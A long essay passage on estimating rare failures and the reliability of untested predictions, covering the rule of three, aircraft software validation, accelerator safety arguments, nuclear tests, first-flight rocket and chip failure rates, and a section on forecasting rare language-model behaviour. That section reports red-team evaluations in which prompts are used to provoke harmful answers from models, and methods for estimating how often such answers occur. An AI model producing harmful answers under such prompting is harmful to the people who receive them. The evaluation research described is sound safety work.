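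The simple rule adds the two separate effects, so if boosting one gene raises a measurement by 2 units and boosting another raises it by 3, the rule predicts a rise of 5 for the pair. Every neural network made larger errors than this rule. The networks were also no better at finding the surprising pairs, whose joint effect differs from the sum, than a rule that predicts no change at all. For single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently predicted the effect better than using the average effect of the genes in that data.

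A simple linear model that had learned from earlier experiments of the same kind on a different type of cell consistently beat the other methods. Measurements of millions of undisturbed cells had helped very little. This fits the difference between seeing and doing, since the useful data came from interventions. It also shows that old experiments can reduce the need for new ones, because results from switching genes in one type of cell can improve predictions for another.

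Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines they describe as cancerous, but other teams have found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple method beat the best neural networks, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as leading methods on ten datasets.

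The result depends partly on how researchers score the predictions. *VCBench* (2026) explains that a simple model can get the overall pattern right and still make serious mistakes about which genes change. Some newer scores favour the neural networks, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out". For now, biologists have to test a pair of genes to learn its effect. Better models may remove that need for cells like those already studied.

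### The temptation to skip the test

Faster thinking makes skipping tests more tempting. In the ten-year drug programme, skipping the trials would save seven years and make the programme 3.3 times faster. If an AI could do the research in a day, the trials would still take seven years, but they would seem to be the only thing delaying a cure. Skipping them would then cut the programme from seven years to one day, making it about 2,500 times faster.

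If an AI's last 50 predictions passed their tests, people may be more tempted to skip testing the next one. Skipping the test may be reasonable if the new prediction resembles the earlier ones. But a superhuman AI would be most useful for things nobody has done before, where its record is the least reliable guide.

Small doubts can also add up when a plan depends on several untested steps. If each of ten predictions has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A team that tests each step before starting the next can find and correct a mistake, whereas carrying out all ten steps at once would show only that the plan had failed, perhaps too late to prevent harm.

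Testing can also do harm, because patients may die while they wait for a drug that works. An ideal reasoner would therefore sometimes recommend acting on an untested prediction. It would compare the harm from waiting with the harm from being wrong, which requires knowing how often such predictions fail. In drug development, people know this rate roughly because they have run the trials. Based on those trials, an AI-designed drug that has just passed its first safety trial is still more likely than not to fail when doctors test whether it works. In a field where nobody has tested any such predictions, the AI would also have to estimate its own failure rate.

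## Estimating the chance of events that have never happened

If a machine has run 1,000 times without failing, the simplest estimate of its failure rate is zero. That estimate is risky, because a machine that fails on average once in 5,000 runs has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 without failing. The Good–Turing estimate from the birdwatching example also gives zero, since nothing in this record has happened exactly once. Even a superhuman AI would need an additional assumption, a theory or a great deal more testing to get a better estimate.

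### The rule of three

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of failing, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so statisticians look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

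p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a machine's failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that also depends on what we believed about the machine before testing it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would give no harmful answers on a 313-prompt test 73% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that figure to 5%.

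### Three billion hours of testing

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation showing that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft just meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. If they tested 1,000 copies at once, they would need about 340 years.

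Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

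Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line to predict the rate after further fixes. For six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed before the predicted rate reached the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The shortcut fails because the bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first, and each later bug takes longer to find and lowers the failure rate less when fixed. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer.

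Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 runs and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion. But experiments found a much smaller benefit, partly because an input that confuses one team often confuses the others. Copies of a single AI that checked one another's work would probably share even more mistakes.

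Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now run far longer tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini welcome this but point out that other doubts then matter more. The simulation may differ from real use, or the program that checks the results may have bugs. The limit on what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it, and Littlewood and Strigini deny ever having proposed a fixed one.

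### How much depends on the starting belief

The rule of three gives a bound, but someone choosing between two actions usually needs a single probability. Laplace's formula, which also gave the best forecast for the urn, supplies one. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next run fails after n clean runs is:

1/(n + 2)

After 1,000 clean runs this is 1 in 1,002, about a third of the bound from the rule of three. But a different starting belief, or prior, can give a very different answer from the same record:

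| Belief before the test | Chance that the next run fails after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 1 in 1,002 |
| The machine has a 50% chance of being perfect; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 1 in 1 million |
| The machine has a 99% chance of being perfect; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 1 in 99 million |

An ideal reasoner would update each of these beliefs correctly and still get three different answers. With enough runs, all three answers would approach the true rate, but very rare failures would require more runs than anyone can carry out.

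A prior can have good evidence behind it, such as the physics of how a part fails or earlier experience with the same material (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022, *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*). A superhuman AI could probably use both better than an engineer could, but there may be little experience with a new kind of system. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's formula to design methods that have succeeded every time so far. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the formula gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target, assuming it resembles the others.

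They also show that someone who starts with almost no information should, after any period of failure-free running, give the system an even chance of lasting as long again. She would need to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion. If she claims a million hours after a test of only 1,000, she must have had nearly all of that confidence before the test began.

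More recent work uses conservative Bayesian inference to try to base such claims only on beliefs an engineer can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that this method finds the most pessimistic result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure a machine fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and will say nothing more. Before any test, the worst case is a 10% chance that the machine fails on every run. After 1,000 clean runs, the most pessimistic prior consistent with her belief gives the next run about a 1 in 7,200 chance of failing. If she can defend more detailed beliefs, the result moves towards the ordinary Bayesian one, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows. Using the most pessimistic prior stops her from adding optimism she cannot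 justify, but the answer is still only as good as her reasons for being 90% sure.

### When a few events do most of the harm

A record of many accidents can also mislead if a few enormous ones account for most of the harm. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Suppose 90% of the accidents in an industry cost $1 million, 9% cost $10 million, 0.9% cost $100 million, and so on, up to one in a million that costs $1 trillion. Each step up is about ten times rarer but ten times more expensive, so each adds about the same amount to the long-run average of $6.4 million.

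| Accidents on record | Largest cost in 90% of such records | Average cost in those records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million or less | $2.7 million |
| 10,000 | $10 billion or less | $4.5 million |
| Unlimited | $1 trillion | $6.4 million |

An average taken from 100 past accidents would underestimate the true average cost by more than half in 90% of cases. In the other 10% it would overestimate it, because a single $1 billion accident adds $10 million to the average of 100. If the pattern continued with no upper limit on the cost of an accident, the true average would be infinite, and the average of past accidents would never converge, however long the record.

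After a researcher has measured the heights of 100 adults, the next one will barely change the average. But when losses are heavy-tailed, the next accident may cause a larger loss than all the earlier ones combined, so she needs to know what could limit it. A map might show, for instance, that a burst dam could flood only one valley. A superhuman AI might be very good at finding such limits, but it could not work them out from the average of past losses.

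### Records that only survivors can read

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this complicated the safety case for particle accelerators. Critics feared that high-energy collisions might destroy the planet, for example by creating a form of matter that would convert all of it. Physicists replied that particles from space have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Earth is still here. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reply, since anyone who checks whether their planet has survived will find that it has, however dangerous such collisions are.

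Survivors can underestimate the risk of their own destruction. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, and each dangerous planet has a 50% chance of being destroyed every century. After ten centuries, about one dangerous planet will be left. Its historians will find no catastrophe in those ten centuries and will use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound of about 30% per century, although the true risk is 50%.

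One objection is that survival is still good evidence of safety. Of the roughly 1,001 planets that still have historians, 1,000 are safe, so a historian who does not know which kind she lives on can be 99.9% sure that hers is safe. The philosopher John Leslie gave a similar example, in which a prisoner survives because every member of a large firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

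This objection is weaker if the danger comes from the laws of physics. Those laws are the same everywhere, so either all 2,000 planets are safe or all are dangerous. In a large enough universe, somebody will survive in either case, and no survivor will find a catastrophe in their planet's past. The safe universe contains about 1,000 times as many survivors, but philosophers disagree about whether a person should think a universe more likely because it contains more people like her. An ideal reasoner would need a rule for this before it could calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and it could not get that rule from an experiment.

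We can often avoid the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on our survival. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, used the Earth's age. If something regularly destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They combined this with earlier work in physics to put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The problem hardly arises for car crashes and most other accidents, because plenty of people remain to count them.

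### When the argument may be wrong

With a good theory, people can estimate the chance of an event without counting past cases. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, the organisers know before selling any tickets that each one has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning. Physicists also used theory for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, and put the chance of making the dangerous matter below 2 in a billion per year.

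Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value. It gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but such reports have a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose too that if this report is flawed, the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening. The overall chance of the disaster is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

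A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The argument about the American accelerator had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3%. The argument did contain a flaw, the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still very low, which shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

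The hardest number to justify is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion and the report's figure would be nearly right. The formula therefore shows that a safety case must justify this number too, though it does not prove that accelerators are dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no one could be confident enough in a chain of reasoning to justify a number that small.

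One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, because there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is reasonable in the pencil case, but people can still dispute how plausible a mechanism has to be before it counts.

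Independent arguments help a great deal. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, that would bring the total back down to about two in a billion. The later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that those that didn't could not shed their electric charge, and that if some neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the damage would already be visible in dense stars.

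### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it could not. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. A Los Alamos report completed in 1946 gave the detailed argument that heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could produce it.

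Nine years later, physicists from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million. As Ord and colleagues recount, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. That reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

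The Trinity calculation only had to show that one rate was larger than another, so it could be somewhat inaccurate and still give the right answer. The designers of Castle Bravo had the harder task of estimating the size of the explosion itself, and omitting a single reaction was enough to spoil their estimate. They had strong reasons to be careful, but they did not know that anything was missing.

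The safe outcome of Trinity also does not prove that its calculation deserved complete trust. If the calculation had been wrong, nobody would have been left to learn from the mistake. The 1946 report itself called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Rare failures of AI models matter because people use the models so much. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages will happen about 100 times a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to appear after release. However, researchers can easily rerun a model, change its inputs and inspect its internal workings, which they can't do with a planet.

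Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods of estimating how often very small language models, given random text, would choose a particular next word. They studied cases where the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true figures, they ran each model more than four billion times on each kind of text. The methods were limited to about 65,000 runs.

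One approach was importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose someone wants to know how often eight dice all show six. With fair dice, this happens on average once in 1,679,616 throws. She can instead use loaded dice that each show six half the time, so that eight sixes come up about once in 256 throws. Each die shows six three times as often as a fair one, so she counts every success as (1/3)⁸, or 1/6,561, of a success. Multiplying 1/256 by 1/6,561 gives 1/1,679,616, the chance with fair dice, and a few thousand throws are enough for a good estimate.

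Wu and Hilton's other approach recorded the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to extreme values. Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later applied the idea to whole answers and matched brute-force estimates of the chance of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

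Importance sampling can fail badly when the tester has not thought of some kind of failure. Suppose eight ones would be just as disastrous as eight sixes. The loaded dice rarely show ones, so she would almost certainly never see that disaster, and her estimate would be half the true figure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the test produces plenty of failures.

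*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead splits a rare event into several more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized far more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depends partly on how much harm a missed danger would do.

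In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the behaviour of full-sized models. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts. The researchers estimated this probability for every request in a small test set. The ten highest values followed a regular pattern, which they extended to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

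Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000. Their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. However, the small and large sets came from the same source, and the researchers did not test what happens when users change their requests in response to the model.

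OpenAI has tried to make its tests look more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write another, so that they could count how often the new model misbehaved. They used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For one of the models, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from real use, and The Decoder reports that the method held up.

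Replaying conversations is still a form of counting, so the rule of three applies. Even if one model had answered all 1.3 million without a certain kind of failure, that failure could still occur as often as once in about 430,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, that would be about 2,300 failures a day.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looked for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimated how likely such prompts were. The estimates for 12 models varied substantially between models and with the assumed mix of prompts. A model therefore has no single failure rate that testers could measure once and apply everywhere.

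### What a better reasoner could improve

A superhuman AI could not shorten the three billion hours of testing for a machine that it can observe only from outside. If it could read the machine's software, it might prove that certain failures are impossible, and it would probably make fewer mistakes in long proofs than people do. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. If the description leaves out ice on a sensor, the proof does not rule out failures caused by ice.

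Better reasoning could also reveal warning signs that people overlook. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong, partly because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. An ideal reasoner could not have deduced radioactivity from Kelvin's temperature data, but it would have trusted his figure less because many geologists had reasons to think the Earth was much older.

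An AI could also search for independent arguments and for smaller accidents that a theory predicts. A theory of dam failures, for example, should predict how often dams leak, which engineers can check by counting leaks. If the AI could reduce the chance of a serious flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the total risk in the one-in-a-billion example would fall from one in a million to about one in 90 million.

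People would first need a reason to believe that the AI's arguments were so rarely flawed. If they relied only on its record, then by the rule of three they would need to check about 300,000 of its arguments without finding a serious flaw.

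## How often first attempts at new technology fail

Engineers and doctors have long records of trying new things, though no AI has a record of 300,000 checked arguments. A first-of-a-kind design is one that people are building or using for the first time, so it has no operating record. Many such designs fail, even after expert teams have worked on them for years. "Failure" can mean anything from an exploded rocket to a chip that needs a small correction, so failure rates for different technologies aren't directly comparable.

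### New rockets

Rocket failures are easy to count because launches are hard to hide. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) lists 22 brand-new rockets that first flew from 1990 onwards, and half of them failed on that flight. Only three of the ten that first flew from 2000 onwards failed, which Seradata took as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable. But three failures in ten flights could come from a true failure rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

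A later table from the same database, in Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, covers rockets introduced since 2010. It shows no clear improvement:

| Flight | Failures, rockets new since 1990 (counted in 2013) | Failures, rockets new since 2010 (counted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 (50%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Second | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Third | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
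| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

The newer table ends with the German rocket Spectrum, which fell into the sea in March 2025 after about 30 seconds of flight. Wall (2025), in *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025*, describes four more first flights that year. Eris from Australia and Hanbit-Nano from South Korea crashed, while Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A from China reached orbit. Adding these four gives 20 failures in 44 first flights, which is still 45%. In early 2026 another Chinese rocket, Ceres-2, failed on its first flight, according to *Rocket Report*. (Neither article is a complete list of new rockets, so the true rate may be slightly different.)

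Rockets in general are much more reliable. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) counts 8 failures in 259 attempts to reach orbit in 2024, or 3%, down from 6% in 2023. Three of the eight were first or second flights of new rockets. The definition of failure is strict and includes any rocket that misses its correct orbit. The first Ariane 6 counts as a failure although it delivered 9 of its 11 payloads correctly.

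Failure rates fall after the second flight partly because engineers fix what went wrong and partly because the worst rockets never fly again. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) gives the example of ABL Space, which raised about half a billion dollars, failed on its first launch, lost its second rocket in a ground test and then switched to making missiles. Rockets can also fail after early successes. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, an American rocket, reached orbit on its first two flights but failed on its fifth, in November 2026. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* reports that this was the company's first outright rocket failure in its 20-year history.

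New rockets fail on their first flight much less often when the company building them has experience. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) examined 29 rockets launched between 1980 and early 2002 that were not directly derived from older ones. Fourteen failed on their first flight. The failure rate was 33% for experienced companies and 73% for novices, which fits 6 failures out of 18 and 8 out of 11.

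### Chips that need a second try

Chip designers test a design in simulation before they pay a factory to make the first batch. If that batch has a serious flaw, they correct the design and pay for another manufacturing run, called a respin. Going into production without a respin is called "first-silicon success".

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey chip designers about how often their first attempts succeed. Siemens' *Part 12* reports a success rate of about 30% over the 20 years before 2022 and 24% in 2022. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a rate of 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in the latest survey.

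The long decline may be smaller than it looks, because in 2024 the organisers changed how they recruit participants. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* cautions that results from before and after the change are not exactly comparable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, so the fall between them is better evidence. Even so, Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had only 320 participants working on this type of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. Many participants were designing processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex.

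A respin is a much milder failure than a lost rocket. Engineers usually find the flaw in a laboratory, before any customer has the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes an industry executive who says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

### Plants that fall short

Companies build chemical plants and refineries to run for decades, so they have good reason to get them right. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers 44 North American plants. Most of them used some technology new to commercial production.

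Planners usually expect a plant to produce at least 85% of its design output. In the second half of their first year, 22 of the 43 plants with production data fell short of this, and about ten produced half or less of their design output. Many owners of plants in this last group permanently lowered their expectations, and most of those who did reported losing money.

The earliest cost estimates were even worse, averaging 49% of the final cost even after Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Doubling every estimate would have corrected the average but not the spread. A plant that eventually cost $100 million would typically have had an early estimate of $27 million to $72 million, or $54 million to $144 million after doubling.

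### The first people to take a drug

A new medicine can fail its first human trial without hurting anyone. Half of all drugs do not get past phase I, mostly because they behave poorly in the body, cause tolerable side effects or lose their funding. Serious harm is rare, and the best-known case is TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases.

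In March 2006, staff at a London trial unit gave the drug TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, all six men had a severe immune reaction, and their organs soon began to fail. All six survived with intensive care, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The drug, an antibody, stimulated immune cells through CD28, a protein on their surface. Researchers later found that some of these cells carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys, so the monkeys could not have had the same reaction. Laboratory tests on human cells had not revealed the danger either, because the antibody provokes a strong response only when it is held in place, and in those tests it floated freely.

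Better reasoning could still have prevented much of the harm. A researcher could have calculated from how tightly the drug binds to CD28 that the first dose would occupy about 90% of its targets in the body, which was a strong reason to start much lower. The staff also dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so the others had already received the drug when the first man fell ill. An ideal reasoner would probably have chosen a far smaller dose and a longer wait between doses, even without knowing that the monkeys were a poor guide.

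### Parts, interactions and unrealistic tests

New designs often fail because many parts have to work at once. Suppose a machine has 50 new parts, each with a 98% chance of working, and the failures are independent. The chance that every part works is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

If each part were ten times less likely to fail, the chance would rise to 0.998⁵⁰, or 90%.

Parts that work alone can also interfere with each other. In a machine with n parts, the number of pairs is:

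n(n − 1)/2

Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful interaction, the chance of having none is 29% with 50 parts and 0.7% with 100. Chip engineers have a similar rule of thumb that the complexity of checking a chip grows roughly as the square of the complexity of its design, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*.

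On the first flight of the Japanese rocket Kairos, in March 2024, the safety system detected a minor deviation in speed, thrust and direction and blew the rocket up five seconds after launch. According to Slingshot, investigators blamed the system's limits, which engineers had set too strictly for the rocket.

Designers can avoid many of these problems. If 50 parts form a chain in which only neighbours can affect each other, just 49 pairs can interact, and the chance of no harmful interaction is 95%. Designers can also reuse parts that have proved reliable. If only five of the 50 parts are new and the rest almost never fail, the whole machine works about 90% of the time.

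In the plants that the RAND study covered, steps that used new technology seem to have caused more trouble than new combinations of proven steps. Merrow and colleagues measured how strongly features of a plant were correlated with its output, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The number of steps that used new technology had a correlation of −0.67 with output, so plants with more of them usually did worse. For new combinations of proven steps, the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be due to chance.

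Interactions between parts may matter more in modern chips. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail when its hardware and software interact in real use, even if every block of the chip is correct and every planned test passes.

Realistic tests are hard to arrange for something nobody has used before. The TGN1412 tests used the wrong animal and the wrong laboratory conditions, and NASA's Mars Observer, a probe that lost contact in 1993, relied on equipment designed for satellites near Earth. To find these differences, someone had to realise that the test conditions were unlike the real ones, or try the technology in real conditions. Testing each part more often would not have revealed them.

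### What happened when simulation improved

Chip designers simulate so much before manufacturing anything that chips are a good place to look for evidence that simulation can replace some first attempts. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reports that 34% of the largest designs surveyed, with over 80 million logic gates, needed no respin, compared with 27% of designs with under 5 million gates. This is encouraging because larger designs have more parts, and more pairs of parts, that could cause a failure, so we would expect them to need respins more often.

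The teams with small designs were less likely to use the best simulation and checking methods, and they had fewer people to check the work. This suggests that thorough checking can more than make up for the added risk of a larger design, but teams building the largest chips may also have had more experience or reused more proven parts.

The success rate of first attempts at chips stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from a dip to 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Better tools did not raise the rate because designers used them to build more complicated chips.

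Complexity then seems to have grown faster than the tools improved. Harry Foster of Siemens, who writes about the surveys, points to chips that combine many processors with software and must meet new safety and security requirements. He warns, however, that the surveys do not establish the cause of the recent fall. Engineers interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering also mention changes to a chip's specification and companies that design four or five times as many chips without hiring enough people.

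AI tools have not yet reversed the trend. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey used AI or machine learning to check designs outside trial projects. They used it mainly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests covered. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly into their work, and the survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI. The success rate might have been even lower without these tools.

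There seems to be no comparable count yet for hardware that AI systems designed mostly on their own. We could not infer the failure rate from one successful demonstration of an AI-designed part, especially if developers publicise their successes more than their failures.

### What human failure rates imply for AI

A pessimist could argue that a superhuman AI's first attempts will often fail, since experts with good theories and powerful computers still lose almost half of all new rockets. The failure rate has barely changed since the start of the space age. The Space Review counted each rocket family's first attempt to reach orbit, up to 2006, and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures.

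An optimist would reply that people fail for reasons that need not apply to an AI, such as inexperience, haste and lack of money. The gap between novice and experienced rocket companies supports this. So do China's state-built Long March rockets. All five in Slingshot's newer table reached orbit on their first flight, as did Long March 12A. If each had had a 45% chance of failing, six successes in a row would have been a 3% coincidence. (Anyone who looks through a table for a successful family will probably find one, however, and the true failure rate for such rockets could still be as high as 39%.)

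Some failures also have little to do with design. The American company Firefly Aerospace lost a rocket stage on a test stand in 2025 because a tiny amount of contamination got into it during assembly. By March 2026, its Alpha rocket had achieved full success on only three of its seven flights (Dinner, 2026, *Firefly Aerospace's Alpha rocket reaches orbit on 1st launch since explosive accidents*). A more intelligent designer could have prevented the contamination only by improving how people or robots assembled the rocket.

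Other failures are expected, as when SpaceX flies its giant Starship rocket to find out what breaks and then fixes it. On the first full-scale test, in 2023, several engines did not ignite and the tumbling rocket destroyed itself, according to WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion*. Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, in September 2026, according to Live Science's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time*.

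Accepting a high risk of failure can be sensible. Suppose $10 million of extra checking would raise a test's chance of success from 50% to 80%. If a failed test costs $20 million, the checking saves only $6 million on average (30% of $20 million), so an ideal reasoner would skip it. If a failed test costs $1 billion, the checking saves $300 million on average and is worth doing. High failure rates in cheap tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the same team would do if it had only one try.

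But this does not easily explain the failures of the RAND plants. Their owners expected to make money and were not running experiments, yet half the plants still fell short. Inexperience and poor planning probably explain some of these failures, but the study also found a cause that is harder to fix.

Engineers need to know how much heat and material will flow through each step of a plant to choose equipment of the right size. They can take these figures from earlier plants or calculate them from chemical theory. Plants performed better when more of the figures came from earlier plants, and this correlation, 0.76, was the strongest among the eight measures of new technology that Merrow and colleagues compared. A superhuman AI could calculate far better than engineers in the 1970s, but if the theory left out something important, as it did at Castle Bravo, the AI would need measurements that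 nobody had made.

Chips are different because many of their flaws are mistakes in logic. Finding these mistakes takes only computation, so an ideal reasoner would find every one before manufacture. A superhuman AI might do much better than the 5% in the latest survey, even on its first attempt at a new chip.

A superhuman AI would still have trouble with some flaws in chip designs. Checking cannot ensure that a chip does what customers want if they have not decided what that is. Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, also depend on physical details that are harder to simulate. In its 2022 survey, Siemens found that nearly half of the designs with under a million gates had to be revised and manufactured again because of analogue problems.

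So the same failure rate can mean very different things for an AI, depending on how many of the failures someone could have deduced beforehand. Nobody has sorted the failed rockets, chips and plants this way. Doing so would be difficult, because a cause often looks obvious once investigators have found it.

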